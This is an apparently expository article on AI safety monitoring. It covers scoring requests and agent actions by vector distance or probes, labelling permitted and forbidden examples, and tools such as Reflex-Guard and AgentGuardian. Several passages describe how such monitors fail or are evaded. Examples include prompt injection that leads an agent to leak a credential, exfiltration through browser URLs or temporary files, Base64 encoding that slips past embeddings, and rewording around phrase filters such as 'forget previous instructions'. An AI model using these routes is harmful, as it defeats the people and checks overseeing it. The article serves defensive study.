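# Measuring the Intent of AI Users and Models as Distance from a Permitted Region

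## What it means to measure intent against a boundary

Measuring intent against a boundary is a method of supervising AI systems. A monitoring program converts a request, a model's internal state or a proposed action into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The operator defines a region of permitted vectors in advance, and the program intervenes when a new vector lies too far outside it. The method is appealing because nobody can write a rule for every phrasing of a request, but the program can give any phrasing a graded score.

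Suppose an agent (a language model that can operate software tools on someone's behalf) must move its owner's API credential, the secret key that opens an online service. In one version, the agent puts the key in an approved secrets manager, using access the owner has already granted. In the other, it sends the key to an outsider with no right to it. Nguy (2026), in *Can Semantic Geometry Teach an AI Judgement?*, uses this pair to show that a small change in wording can make a permitted act forbidden. The agent, the object and the verb can stay the same while the destination, the recipient and the authority behind the act differ. A blanket ban on moving credentials would prevent the leak, but it would also block the transfer the owner asked for. The pair is a thought experiment, and Nguy's test data contains no credential transfers.

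### Three meanings of intent

User intent is what the person making a request is trying to achieve, and the wording of the request is weak evidence of it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs ordinary queries, including one about common methods for preventing network intrusions, with harmless and malicious motives. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) asked people to infer the user's goal from the prompt alone, describe it in a sentence and label the prompt safe or harmful. Where several people judged the same prompt, their agreement on harm was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had picked prompts on which an existing classifier was unsure, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. But testing a user-intent detector on hard cases means comparing its output with labels on which people only partly agree.

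Model disposition is what a model is about to do, regardless of what the user wants. For example, the owner may want the safe transfer, but the agent may have read a malicious instruction planted in a web page and be about to send the key elsewhere. Researchers dispute whether the word "intent" fits a machine. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) finds no consensus on a formal definition and notes that a well-known textbook on multiagent systems calls the attempt to define it "the road to hell".

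*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were guaranteed the money without the fire, he would no longer want the fire, so he intended to get the money. If he were guaranteed only that the car would burn anyway, he would still want the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect. This definition depends on what an agent would do if circumstances changed, and a vector captured at one moment can only be evidence about that. A disposition to leak the key is weaker than an intent to leak it, since it means only that the leak is likely to come next.

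An agent's authorised purpose is what its deployers have set it up to do. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) derives this purpose from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration, with policy overriding role and role overriding configuration. It judges the user's wishes against this purpose rather than using them to define it. The same request can therefore suit one agent and not another. A security-analysis agent may properly analyse text written to hijack AI systems, but a travel planner should not follow that text's instructions. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that violate their principal's intent while staying strictly within their access rights. This could happen with the credential if the agent has permission both to read keys and to send messages.

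Authorised purpose sets the boundary, and a system tries to locate user intent and model disposition relative to it. Distinguishing intent from disposition matters when interpreting an alarm. Copty and colleagues count a violation only when the agent's behaviour departs from its purpose, so a malicious request that the agent refuses is only an attempt. A detector that scores requests therefore measures attempts, and it must score the agent's actions to measure violations.

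### Where the vectors come from

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector at every token position, and the vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 activations. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so researchers often use the activation at the last position, the only one with access to the whole input.

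A text embedding is a single vector that a separate model produces for a whole text. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses an embedding model that turns each prompt into 384 numbers. It has about 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The model is trained to place texts with related meanings close together. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) specifies that such closeness is meaningful only under the same representation model, so vectors from different embedding models are not comparable.

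An embedding describes a text, and an activation describes how a particular model is processing that text. Embeddings are the natural choice for measuring a user's request and activations for measuring a model's disposition, although researchers also use activations to detect harmful requests. The encoder is the procedure that produces either kind of vector.

### Four measurements on a pair of vectors

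Vectors with two numbers each are enough to show the arithmetic. For example, a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (6, 8) can each be drawn as an arrow from the origin on graph paper.

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and c has length 10. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which for a and b gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, which here gives 24/(5×5) = 0.96. It depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at a right angle, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1), and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two tips, which for a and b is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41.

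| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 24 | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| a and c | 50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Vector b is closer to a by Euclidean distance, but c is closer by cosine because c is a longer vector pointing in the same direction as a.

Many systems, including Reflex-Guard, remove the disagreement by dividing every vector by its own length. Then a and c both become (0.6, 0.8) and b becomes (0.8, 0.6). Nguy shows that between vectors of length one, the dot product equals the cosine and the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cosine), which for a and b is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. All three measures now put any set of vectors in the same order of closeness, so adding them together with positive weights gives a system no extra information about that order.

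It is also easy to read too much into a cosine. *SAHOO* (2026) points out that random vectors with many entries usually have a cosine near 0, so 0.6 doesn't mean "60 per cent the same". A cosine should be compared with others from the same encoder. Ferrao and colleagues embedded different people's descriptions of the same user's goal and found an average cosine of 0.62. Descriptions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, reached 0.50 against the human ones. The difference of 0.12 is more informative than either figure alone.

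Papers throughout the field also use the dot product to measure how far a vector extends along a direction, given by a vector w of length one. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 5 for a and 4.8 for b. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, averages the activations of 100 harmful prompts, subtracts the average for 100 benign ones, and scales the difference to length one to get a direction. The dot product of a new prompt's activations with that direction is the prompt's score for harmful intent.

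### Counting the errors

The false-positive rate (FPR) and true-positive rate (TPR) describe how well a score separates forbidden inputs from permitted ones. The FPR is the share of permitted inputs that the system flags, and the TPR is the share of forbidden inputs that it flags. If a monitor checks 1,000 permitted transfers and flags 10, its FPR is 1 per cent; if it also flags 80 of 100 leaks, its TPR is 80 per cent. Both rates depend on the score threshold used to flag an input.

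AUROC, which requires no threshold, is the probability that a random forbidden input scores higher than a random permitted one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If two permitted inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two forbidden ones score 0.3 and 0.9, the forbidden input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly in practice, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those no operator would tolerate. Llorente-Saguer tested a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 and found that it caught 30 per cent of harmful prompts at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of benign ones.

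### Four steps, and what each takes for granted

Reflex-Guard, which blocks harmful prompts before they reach a language model, is a compact example of the whole procedure. It encodes each prompt as a vector of 384 numbers, scaled to length one. A classifier trained on harmful and benign examples divides the space of these vectors in two. In the simplest version, the classifier takes the dot product of the prompt's vector with learned weights, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability of harm. The system blocks the prompt if that probability is 0.25 or more. The probability rises with distance from a flat boundary but is not itself a distance, and many published "distances" are scores of this kind.

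Encoding assumes that the vector keeps the facts that permission depends on. For the credential, those facts are the recipient and the owner's authority, and the text may not mention the owner's authority at all. Nguy observes that once an action becomes a single vector, a program can no longer check the actor, the destination and the conditions separately. Nguy, who is an inventor on pending patent applications for drift measurement, also reports that distance failed to yield reliable decisions in experiments. The result also depends on the encoder. Llorente-Saguer extracted vectors from the same layer in two ways, once from the last token and once by taking the largest value of each entry across the prompt. The two directions for harmful intent lay 73 degrees apart, a cosine of about 0.29, although both separated harmful from benign prompts well. A model evidently has several usable intent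 vectors, and there is no reason to call one of them the model's own.

Marking out a permitted region from examples assumes that the examples represent the policy. A thousand approved transfers, for instance, are a sample of what people did. The sample may leave out rare but legitimate transfers and include a few that nobody should have approved.

The distance step assumes that requests farther from the permitted region are less permitted. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states the related assumption behind distance-based detectors, that unfamiliar inputs lie relatively far from known data. This assumption is about familiarity rather than permission, so the first legitimate request of a new kind can land far away, and a leak phrased like a routine transfer can land close by. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework that monitors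 agents by embedding distance, lists among its open problems an adversary who keeps the distance under the cut-off while steering the agent into harm.

A threshold works in live use only if live inputs resemble those used to set it. Reflex-Guard's default of 0.25 caught every prompt in two families of disguised attack. For a third family, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless template, Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.03, which blocks more prompts overall and may raise false positives. *Recursive Governance* requires the operator to recompute the stored reference path after any update to the embedding model, because the update makes the old path invalid.

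### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary of intents and boundaries comes from dialogue systems, the software behind customer-service assistants. Each system supports a fixed list of intents, such as booking a flight, and has to detect when a customer wants something else. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected queries for 150 intents, along with queries that fit none of them, in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Classifiers did well on the supported intents but struggled to identify queries that fit none of them.

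*Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary* (Zhang, Xu and Lin, 2020) represents each known intent as a ball, centred on the average of that intent's vectors and with a learned radius. The method treats anything outside every ball as unknown. If the known intents are flights and restaurants, "Can you tell me the name of this song?" should fall outside both balls. When only a quarter of the 77 intents in a banking dataset were treated as known, the method reached 78.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.2 per cent for the best rival. *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2024) argues that a single boundary per intent also encloses space where unknown intents lie.

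In the dialogue research, a request outside the balls is for a service the assistant doesn't offer, and a mistake mildly frustrates a customer. Using the same geometry for security means treating unsupported requests as forbidden, a step that needs a justification the dialogue research didn't require.

Work on unfamiliar inputs to neural networks produced ways to measure distance inside a model. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) finds the closest known class at each layer using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the data spread in each direction. *MahaVar* (2026), a refinement of this method, states its underlying assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds share the same spread.

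The use of directions goes back to attempts to explain image classifiers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) collects examples with and without a concept, such as photos of striped objects and random photos, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at a given layer. The concept's vector is perpendicular to the separating plane. According to *FastCAV* (2025), poor separation means the network has not sufficiently learned the concept by that layer. Good separation is not proof that it has, because any regular difference between the two sets will produce it. For example, Llorente-Saguer had to strip the final punctuation from every prompt because nearly all the harmful prompts ended in a full stop and most of the benign ones did not.

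### What "governance boundary" refers to

The phrase "governance boundary" has no standard meaning. In the geometric sense, it is the edge of a permitted region that is meant to express a policy. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) does not use vectors and applies the phrase to the full set of actions that an organisation's rules, checks and monitoring cover. In McCann's example, an agent can send emails, query databases and browse the web, but a filter inspects only the emails. The agent can send out sensitive data through the browser by putting it in a web address. This action is outside the governance boundary because no check covers it.

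The same paper also applies the term to a software checkpoint that receives a structured description of each proposed action and either performs or rejects it. For the credential, such a checkpoint could compare the destination with a list of approved ones, without measuring similarity. Copty and colleagues likewise write their limits as a structured profile, one part of which covers prohibited behaviour and the conditions for refusal or escalation.

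The system will allow any action inside a permitted region, whereas an action inside McCann's boundary of coverage is only subject to some rule or check, which may well forbid it.

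## Turning a written policy into a region that can be tested

A program that measures distance can't directly use a written rule such as "an agent must not disclose credentials to outsiders." It needs examples labeled as permitted or forbidden, so someone has to decide what counts as one example, what each label means, and whether to describe permitted behavior, forbidden behavior or both. Even a perfect encoder can only reproduce the boundary that these choices imply.

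### A prompt, an exchange, an action or a run

Most datasets label prompts. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared these labels with labels on exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and a model's response. They sent about 6,000 prompts to seven models and had another language model judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. In the source datasets, 53 per cent of the prompts were labelled malicious, but the judge rated only 3.7 per cent of the 41,944 responses harmful. The prompt and exchange labels matched on 50.46 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Most of the mismatches were safe responses to prompts labelled malicious.

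Part of this gap arises because two of the four source datasets label prompt injection (text written to override a system's instructions) as malicious, and an injected instruction may ask for nothing harmful. The differences between models are harder to attribute to labelling. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one of the seven models, 159 did so with only one model and 18 with all seven. An operator therefore needs labelled exchanges with the model actually in use to stop harmful output, and labelled prompts, including those the model refused, to identify who is attempting harm.

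Judging exchanges means waiting for some of the response, but not necessarily all of it. The classifiers that Mishra and colleagues trained reached about 85 to 95 per cent of their full-response performance after reading the first 30 per cent of a response.

With agents, the unit can be one action, such as a call to a software tool, or a whole run of actions. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gets an agent to export sensitive data to a temporary file and then email the file. Either action could be routine on its own, and only the sequence reveals the leak.

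Copty and colleagues simulated 10,439 runs in which an attacker had planted instructions, and labelled a run a violation only if the agent completed the attacker's whole objective. That happened in 2,480 runs. Labelling the inputs instead would have marked all 10,439 as attacks. A drawback of their rule is that an agent that got halfway through the attack gets the same label as one that ignored it.

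### What a label means

An "unsafe" label can refer to a prompt's topic, its writer's purpose, the likely consequence of answering it, or a judgement that a model should refuse. A prompt can easily be unsafe in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a history student who asks how a nerve agent works raises a dangerous topic for an innocent purpose, and the consequence depends on how much detail the answer contains.

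*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models refuse the right prompts. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by small edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process is paired with one about killing a person. A well-calibrated model should answer the safe prompts and, "for most applications", refuse the unsafe ones, so the labels are recommendations for a typical deployment. Röttger and colleagues accept that an operator might reasonably refuse a question about staging a massacre for a television show, because users can disguise real requests as fiction. That operator's permitted region would exclude some prompts labelled safe in *XSTest*.

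*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the labelling and produced 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but count as safe. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic requests and rewrote each one into five milder versions. Three other models then voted on whether each version was safe. Because the voters were oversensitive to words such as "illegal", an unmoderated model answered the prompts they rejected. If the voters judged the answer safe, the prompt counted as safe too. An OR-Bench label can therefore reflect either what a prompt asks for or how one particular model answered it.

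The boundary also depends on which models vote. GPT-4 agreed with each of the other two voters on 82 to 83 per cent of prompts. Cui and colleagues left out Claude 3 Opus, which agreed with those two on only 53 to 56 per cent because it labelled many more prompts toxic, including a request for money-making strategies that are morally ambiguous but not necessarily illegal. A panel of models as strict as Claude 3 Opus would have produced a smaller permitted region from the same prompts.

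The panel's voting errors matter more for forbidden examples than for permitted ones. In a check on 100 prompts, the panel passed 16 per cent of the toxic prompts and rejected 4 per cent of the safe ones. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts are toxic, only 1.8 per cent of the prompts passed as safe will be toxic. But at the same rates, the panel would reject 84 toxic prompts and 36 safe ones, so anyone who trains on the rejects as forbidden examples would be using a set that is 30 per cent safe prompts. The true error rates may be higher, since the panel's own vote helped to decide the correct answers in the check.

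Experiments often combine labels with different meanings. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trains a detector on XSTest and tests it on OR-Bench. In XSTest, a "safe" prompt is one that a model should answer, while in OR-Bench it is one that a panel of models accepted.

Some researchers let the monitored model influence which prompts are labeled permitted. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector with 800 permitted examples, 200 of them derived from OR-Bench. The researchers kept only prompts that the model did not directly refuse, arguing that a detector reading the model's internals can't call a request benign if the model already treats it as harmful. This makes the detector easier to train, but the resulting region partly reproduces the model's existing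 refusals, so an operator can't use it to find out which of them are mistaken.

### How far annotators agree

Human annotators following the same guidelines also draw different boundaries. Two people labelled 1,050 of the exchanges that Mishra and colleagues collected and agreed on 92.6 per cent of them (kappa 0.66), but one marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other 103. A system trained on the first person's labels would forbid about 50 per cent more than one trained on the second's.

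Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly every item gets the same label. Two experts checked 1,319 of OR-Bench's hardest prompts and agreed on over 97 per cent, but they flagged only 38 prompts between them. Even if they had never flagged the same prompt, they would have agreed on 97.1 per cent. On a different sample of 100 prompts, three crowd workers agreed on only 43 per cent.

People can also agree on the direction of harm, meaning which things are worse than others, but disagree on the threshold. For *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated how harmful prompts about disability were. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. On yes-or-no labels for model responses, the average kappa was only 0.31, and annotators disputed 143 of 525 pairs. Each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories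 close to their own experience of disability, so the choice of annotators partly determines the policy.

Agreement is sometimes stronger. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 participants rated the harm in model responses on a five-point scale and reached an alpha of about 0.80. Alpha, like kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, but on a graded scale it can count close ratings as partial agreement, where yes-or-no labels would simply differ. Agreement also depends on the prompts. When Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel prompts chosen for their difficulty, the new labels contradicted the original dataset on 28 per cent of them.

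*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators, with examples from language models acting as annotators. Operational failures are mistakes, such as labelling the prompt instead of the response. Policy ambiguity arises when the instructions don't settle a case, such as a harmful request inside a hypothetical scenario. Value pluralism covers real differences of view, for instance about sexual content. Training annotators reduces mistakes, and rewriting the policy reduces ambiguity. Neither settles a difference in values, so someone with authority over the deployment has to decide. A majority vote produces a label in all three cases without showing what caused the disagreement.

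### Regions drawn from one side or both

Suppose an encoder turns each input into a single number. Permitted examples lie at 1, 2 and 3, and forbidden ones at 7, 8 and 9. A region learned from permitted examples alone might allow everything within 2 of their average, from 0 to 4. A region learned from forbidden examples alone might block everything from 6 to 10. A classifier trained on both might put the boundary at 5 and block everything above it.

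| New input | Permitted examples only | Forbidden examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 8.5 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 20 | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |
| −12 | Blocked | Passes | Passes |

The methods disagree only on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on both permitted and forbidden examples labels an unfamiliar input according to which side of the boundary it falls on. If the score is distance from the boundary, the input at 20 also scores as more clearly forbidden than any forbidden training example.

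Trained detectors both miss harmful inputs and flag benign ones when the data is unfamiliar. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a detector from the company ProtectAI flagged only 4.2 per cent of benign inputs but caught none of the harmful requests. A detector from another company, Deepset, caught 99.8 per cent of attacks but flagged 82.4 per cent of benign inputs. ProtectAI built its detector for prompt injection, so its failure on harmful requests is partly due to a mismatch of labels. But it also caught only 8 per cent of indirect injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the system reads.

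A detector trained only on permitted examples can accept new benign inputs if the encoder places them near old ones. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a network that learns to reconstruct the vectors of safe inputs and gives new inputs an anomaly score. Complex benign questions on topics far from its training data did not receive unusually high scores. Adding forbidden examples did not consistently help, but the only ones added were plain harmful requests from one dataset.

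A list of banned phrases is a simple way to define a permitted region, using only what is forbidden. Abaev and colleagues report that filters for phrases such as "forget previous instructions" are insufficient against modern attacks. An attacker can get past such a filter by using wording that isn't on the list.

The choice of permitted examples also affects how good a boundary looks. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) separates safe from harmful prompts using changes in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, across a model's layers. The separation weakened when the researchers replaced routine chat requests with benign prompts on sensitive subjects, such as drug use in a story. Testing a boundary only against routine requests therefore doesn't show how well it handles the difficult cases.

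### Two ways to state an agent's permitted purpose

Copty and colleagues use a language model to turn the policies, role and configuration that define an agent's purpose into an Intent Profile. The profile has five parts: the agent's mission, the tasks it may perform, the tools it may use and under what conditions, the data it may draw on, and the behaviour it must refuse or escalate. The sources are ranked, and a lower-ranking source can fill gaps in a higher one but can't override it. If the configuration lets an agent send email and company policy forbids disclosing credentials, the profile should forbid emailing an API key to an outsider.

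The profile is text, and a language model judges requests against it, so the method uses no vectors or distances. The model labels a request malicious if it has an explicit attack objective. Any other request is benign if it fits the profile. If it doesn't fit, it is abusive when the user is deliberately repurposing the agent and out of scope otherwise. An innocent request to a payroll agent for a recipe is therefore out of scope. A system that measures only distance from the permitted region can't distinguish that request from an attack at the same distance.

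Copty and colleagues tested the judge on 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of cases it catches. Averaged over the four classes, F1 was 43 per cent when the judge received only the request and its surrounding conversation, 45 per cent when it also received the raw policies and configuration, and 79 per cent when it received the profile instead. About half of the improvement came from out-of-scope requests, where F1 rose from 8 to 76 per cent.

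Some of that gain may be an artefact of the test setup, because the same model extracted the profiles and vetted the test requests, and short machine-written summaries replaced an organisation's scattered policies. On the simulated runs described earlier, which come from an independent benchmark, using the profile instead of the raw configuration raised AUROC from 0.897 to 0.949. Only 97 of those runs were free of attacks, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary use.

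AgentGuardian builds its rules from behaviour logged during a staging period, when users give the agent legitimate tasks. A program turns each logged tool call into a vector of 150 numbers. Six record quantities such as token counts, time of day and processing time. Another 32 encode the model's reasoning, 16 the type of tool, 64 the tool's input and 32 the result. An algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters and writes a rule for each cluster. The rule gives a range for each numeric attribute and a text pattern generalised from the cluster's inputs. The system allows a later call if it satisfies at least one cluster's rule for that tool and follows a sequence of tools seen during staging.

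Distance helps to write this policy, but the live checks that enforce it use the original values rather than the vectors, so people can read the rules and find mistakes in them. One published rule is supposed to confine a file-reading tool to text files in two folders. As printed, the last alternative in its pattern accepts any path without spaces that starts in the working folder and ends in ".txt". Nobody could spot that mistake by looking at the centre of a cluster in 150 dimensions. The same rule allows reading only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the hours in the logs. These limits reflect past habits, and people may never have decided that reading a file at nine in the evening was wrong.

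Abaev and colleagues learned rules from 60 benign samples for each of two applications. In testing, the system missed 2 of 20 misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 benign ones. It flagged another 6 benign samples because the agent's model had invented a file name or chosen an irrelevant tool. Abaev and colleagues count those 6 as model failures, but users would still have had 14 of 80 legitimate requests rejected or flagged. Some of the misleading inputs were easy to catch, such as an email address with two @ signs. The method assumes that nobody misuses the agent during staging, and its text patterns can't reliably distinguish benign instructions from adversarial ones when a tool accepts free text.

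A profile can forbid actions before anyone tries them. Rules learned from logs can permit actions that nobody approved, so an operator who has both can compare them and review any learned rule that the profile does not support.

### Identical text, different intent

Cui and colleagues give the example of a user who claims to run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. A model should answer, but a thief can send the same words. Suppose 1,000 people send them with identical context, and 30 mean to steal. The encoder's only inputs are the text and the context, so all 1,000 requests get the same vector, the same distance and the same decision. The system must either block them all, which refuses 970 legitimate users, or answer them all, which helps the 30 who mean to steal.

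Moving the threshold only switches between those two outcomes, so the FPR and TPR are either both 0 or both 100 per cent. AUROC within the group is 0.5, counting each tie as half. Blocking a random half of the requests doesn't help either, because it would refuse about 485 legitimate users to stop about 15 thieves.

A better encoder can't fix this, because the input doesn't contain the information that separates the senders. The operator may know that about 3 per cent of such requests are harmful, and can use that figure to decide whether to block the whole group. Blocking is worthwhile only if letting one harmful request through does more than about 32 times (970/30) the damage of refusing a legitimate one. That is hard to believe of common shoplifting methods, but it could be true of instructions for a weapon that kills thousands.

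Further context helps if it differs between senders. Suppose shop owners can verify their business, and 600 of the 1,000 senders do so, including 3 of the 30 thieves. Blocking only the unverified group stops 27 thieves and refuses 373 legitimate users, far fewer than the 970 refused by blocking everyone. Within each group, thieves still look exactly like legitimate users, so the 3 verified thieves can't be told apart from the other 597 verified users. The context must also be hard to fake, so merely claiming in the prompt to own a shop helps little.

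Other kinds of context change the decision without separating the senders. The agent's role can make the question appropriate or inappropriate, but it does so for all 1,000 senders. The model's response doesn't reveal who the thieves are either, because the model will give everyone much the same answer. If that answer is harmless, though, the operator doesn't need to find them. Later actions can reveal more, as when two users use the same words to ask an agent to move a credential, but one then supplies an outsider's address.

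Collecting all this context reduces privacy. Verification requires identity documents or business records, and judging people by their history requires storing it. AgentGuardian logs prompts, the model's reasoning and its outputs. The detector that Copty and colleagues apply to completed runs reads the user's request, every tool call and what each tool returned, which for an email agent can include other people's messages. In the shoplifting example, the operator would have to ask all 1,000 people for proof in order to pick out 30. Legitimate users who can't provide it, or would rather not, are among the 373 refused. The operator can limit the exposure by telling the monitor only whether the business is verified, but somebody still has to inspect the documents.

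## Encoding what a user wants

An operator with a set of labelled prompts still has to turn each prompt into a vector. The operator can send the text to a separate embedding model or take activations from the model that will answer the request. The two methods need different amounts of compute and different levels of access to the model.

### Sending the text to an embedding model

Reflex-Guard, a filter by Ahmed and colleagues, needs no access to the model it protects. A preprocessor first searches the prompt for text disguised in known ways. It decodes any passage written in Base64, a scheme that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An embedding model then computes a vector for each token, and a classifier scores the average of these vectors.

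Reflex-Guard caught all 100 harmful prompts written in Base64 when it decoded them first, but only 7 per cent without decoding, because the embedding model places the undecoded strings close to harmless text.

Ahmed and colleagues trained seven classifiers on 13,000 harmful prompts and 13,000 benign ones. The harmful prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, and the benign ones came from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. On held-out prompts, the best classifier, which combines many decision trees, caught 95.9 per cent of the harmful ones and had an AUROC of 0.990. Logistic regression, which has a flat boundary, did almost as well, catching 94.7 per cent with an AUROC of 0.984.

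The published figures for false alarms are hard to reconcile. 95.2 per cent of the prompts flagged by the best classifier were harmful, so about one flag in 20 was a mistake. But Ahmed and colleagues report that none of 2,000 benign test prompts scored above 0.027 with that classifier. If so, the default threshold of 0.25 would have produced no false alarms on those prompts. An operator should measure the false positive rate again before relying on either figure.

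The embedding takes about 35 milliseconds on a modest graphics processor, and the classifier adds a few more. The classifier with the best catch rate, 95.9 per cent, took 44.7 milliseconds. The paper's headline pairs that rate with 37.6 milliseconds, which is a different classifier's time. With all overheads included, logistic regression averaged 53 milliseconds, and one request in 100 took more than 326. The paper compares these times with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, Meta's language model for detecting unsafe text, but that figure comes from earlier work rather than a test on the same hardware.

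### Using the model that receives the request

Obtaining activations takes less extra time if the model is already processing the prompt. Llorente-Saguer found that scoring a prompt added 4 milliseconds to the model's normal work, and took 26 milliseconds when a small model had to run just for the score. Dedicated safety classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds on the same processor.

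Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a small neural network on the last token's activation in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The network took under a millisecond per prompt, and its F1 was 99 per cent on WildJailbreak and 83 and 84 per cent on two other datasets. The WildJailbreak score covers only plain prompts, because the researchers left out the ones written as jailbreaks (designed to get past a model's safety training). The network's success is weak evidence for their conclusion that safety information in the model is linearly separable, because a six-layer network can also draw curved boundaries.

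Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) used a linear probe in *Learning to Stay Safe* and report an AUROC above 0.9 on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The most informative layer differed between models, so they scored each layer separately and combined the scores.

| Work | Source of the vector | Access needed | Added time per prompt | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Separate embedding model | Text only | 38 ms or more | AUROC 0.969 to 0.990 |
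| Llorente-Saguer | One layer of the model | Model internals | 4 ms, or 26 ms if run separately | Mean AUROC 0.982 |
| Khatri and colleagues | Final layer of the model | Model internals | Under 1 ms | F1 of 83 to 99 per cent |

The AUROC figures for the two encoders are almost the same, but they come from different test prompts, and none of these researchers compared both encoders on one test set. The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the operator can see the protected model's activations. An operator who reaches the model through a provider's interface usually can't, and has to encode the text separately. A small open model can do this, but its activations describe how the small model processes the prompt, not how the protected model does.

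A text encoder also keeps working when the operator replaces the answering model, whereas a probe on activations needs refitting. Apart from speed, the main advantage of activations is that researchers can test whether the signal affects what the model does.

### From labelled prompts to a direction

The usual way to get a score from activations is the difference of means. Llorente-Saguer applies it in these steps:

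1. Collect labelled prompts. The experiments used 100 harmful ones from AdvBench, a set of blunt harmful instructions, and 100 benign ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.
2. Run every prompt through the model and save the activations at each layer.
3. Pool the activations, so that each prompt has one vector per layer. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's activation. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each entry across all the tokens.
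4. At each layer, average the harmful vectors, average the benign ones, and subtract the benign average from the harmful one.
5. Divide the difference by its own length.
6. Choose the layer whose direction best separates a fresh set of labelled prompts, here 50 of each kind.
7. Score a new prompt by taking the dot product of its pooled vector with the direction.

If m_H and m_B are the harmful and benign averages and h(x) is the pooled vector for prompt x, the direction w and the score s are

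w = (m_H − m_B) / ‖m_H − m_B‖

s(x) = w · h(x)

where the double bars mean length. Suppose two benign prompts have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 2), and two harmful ones have (4, 6) and (6, 6). The averages are (2, 2) and (5, 6), the difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives w = (0.6, 0.8). The benign average scores 2.8 and the harmful average 7.8. A new prompt at (4, 5) scores 6.4, which is closer to the harmful average.

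The difference of means is the best linear choice when both classes form bell-shaped clouds that spread equally in every direction. Real activations don't fit this description, so Llorente-Saguer also tried a method called Soft-AUC. It starts from the difference of means and rotates the direction step by step so that harmful prompts score above benign ones more often. The rotation averaged only 9°, and it raised mean AUROC from 0.975 to 0.982.

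### Results on twelve small models

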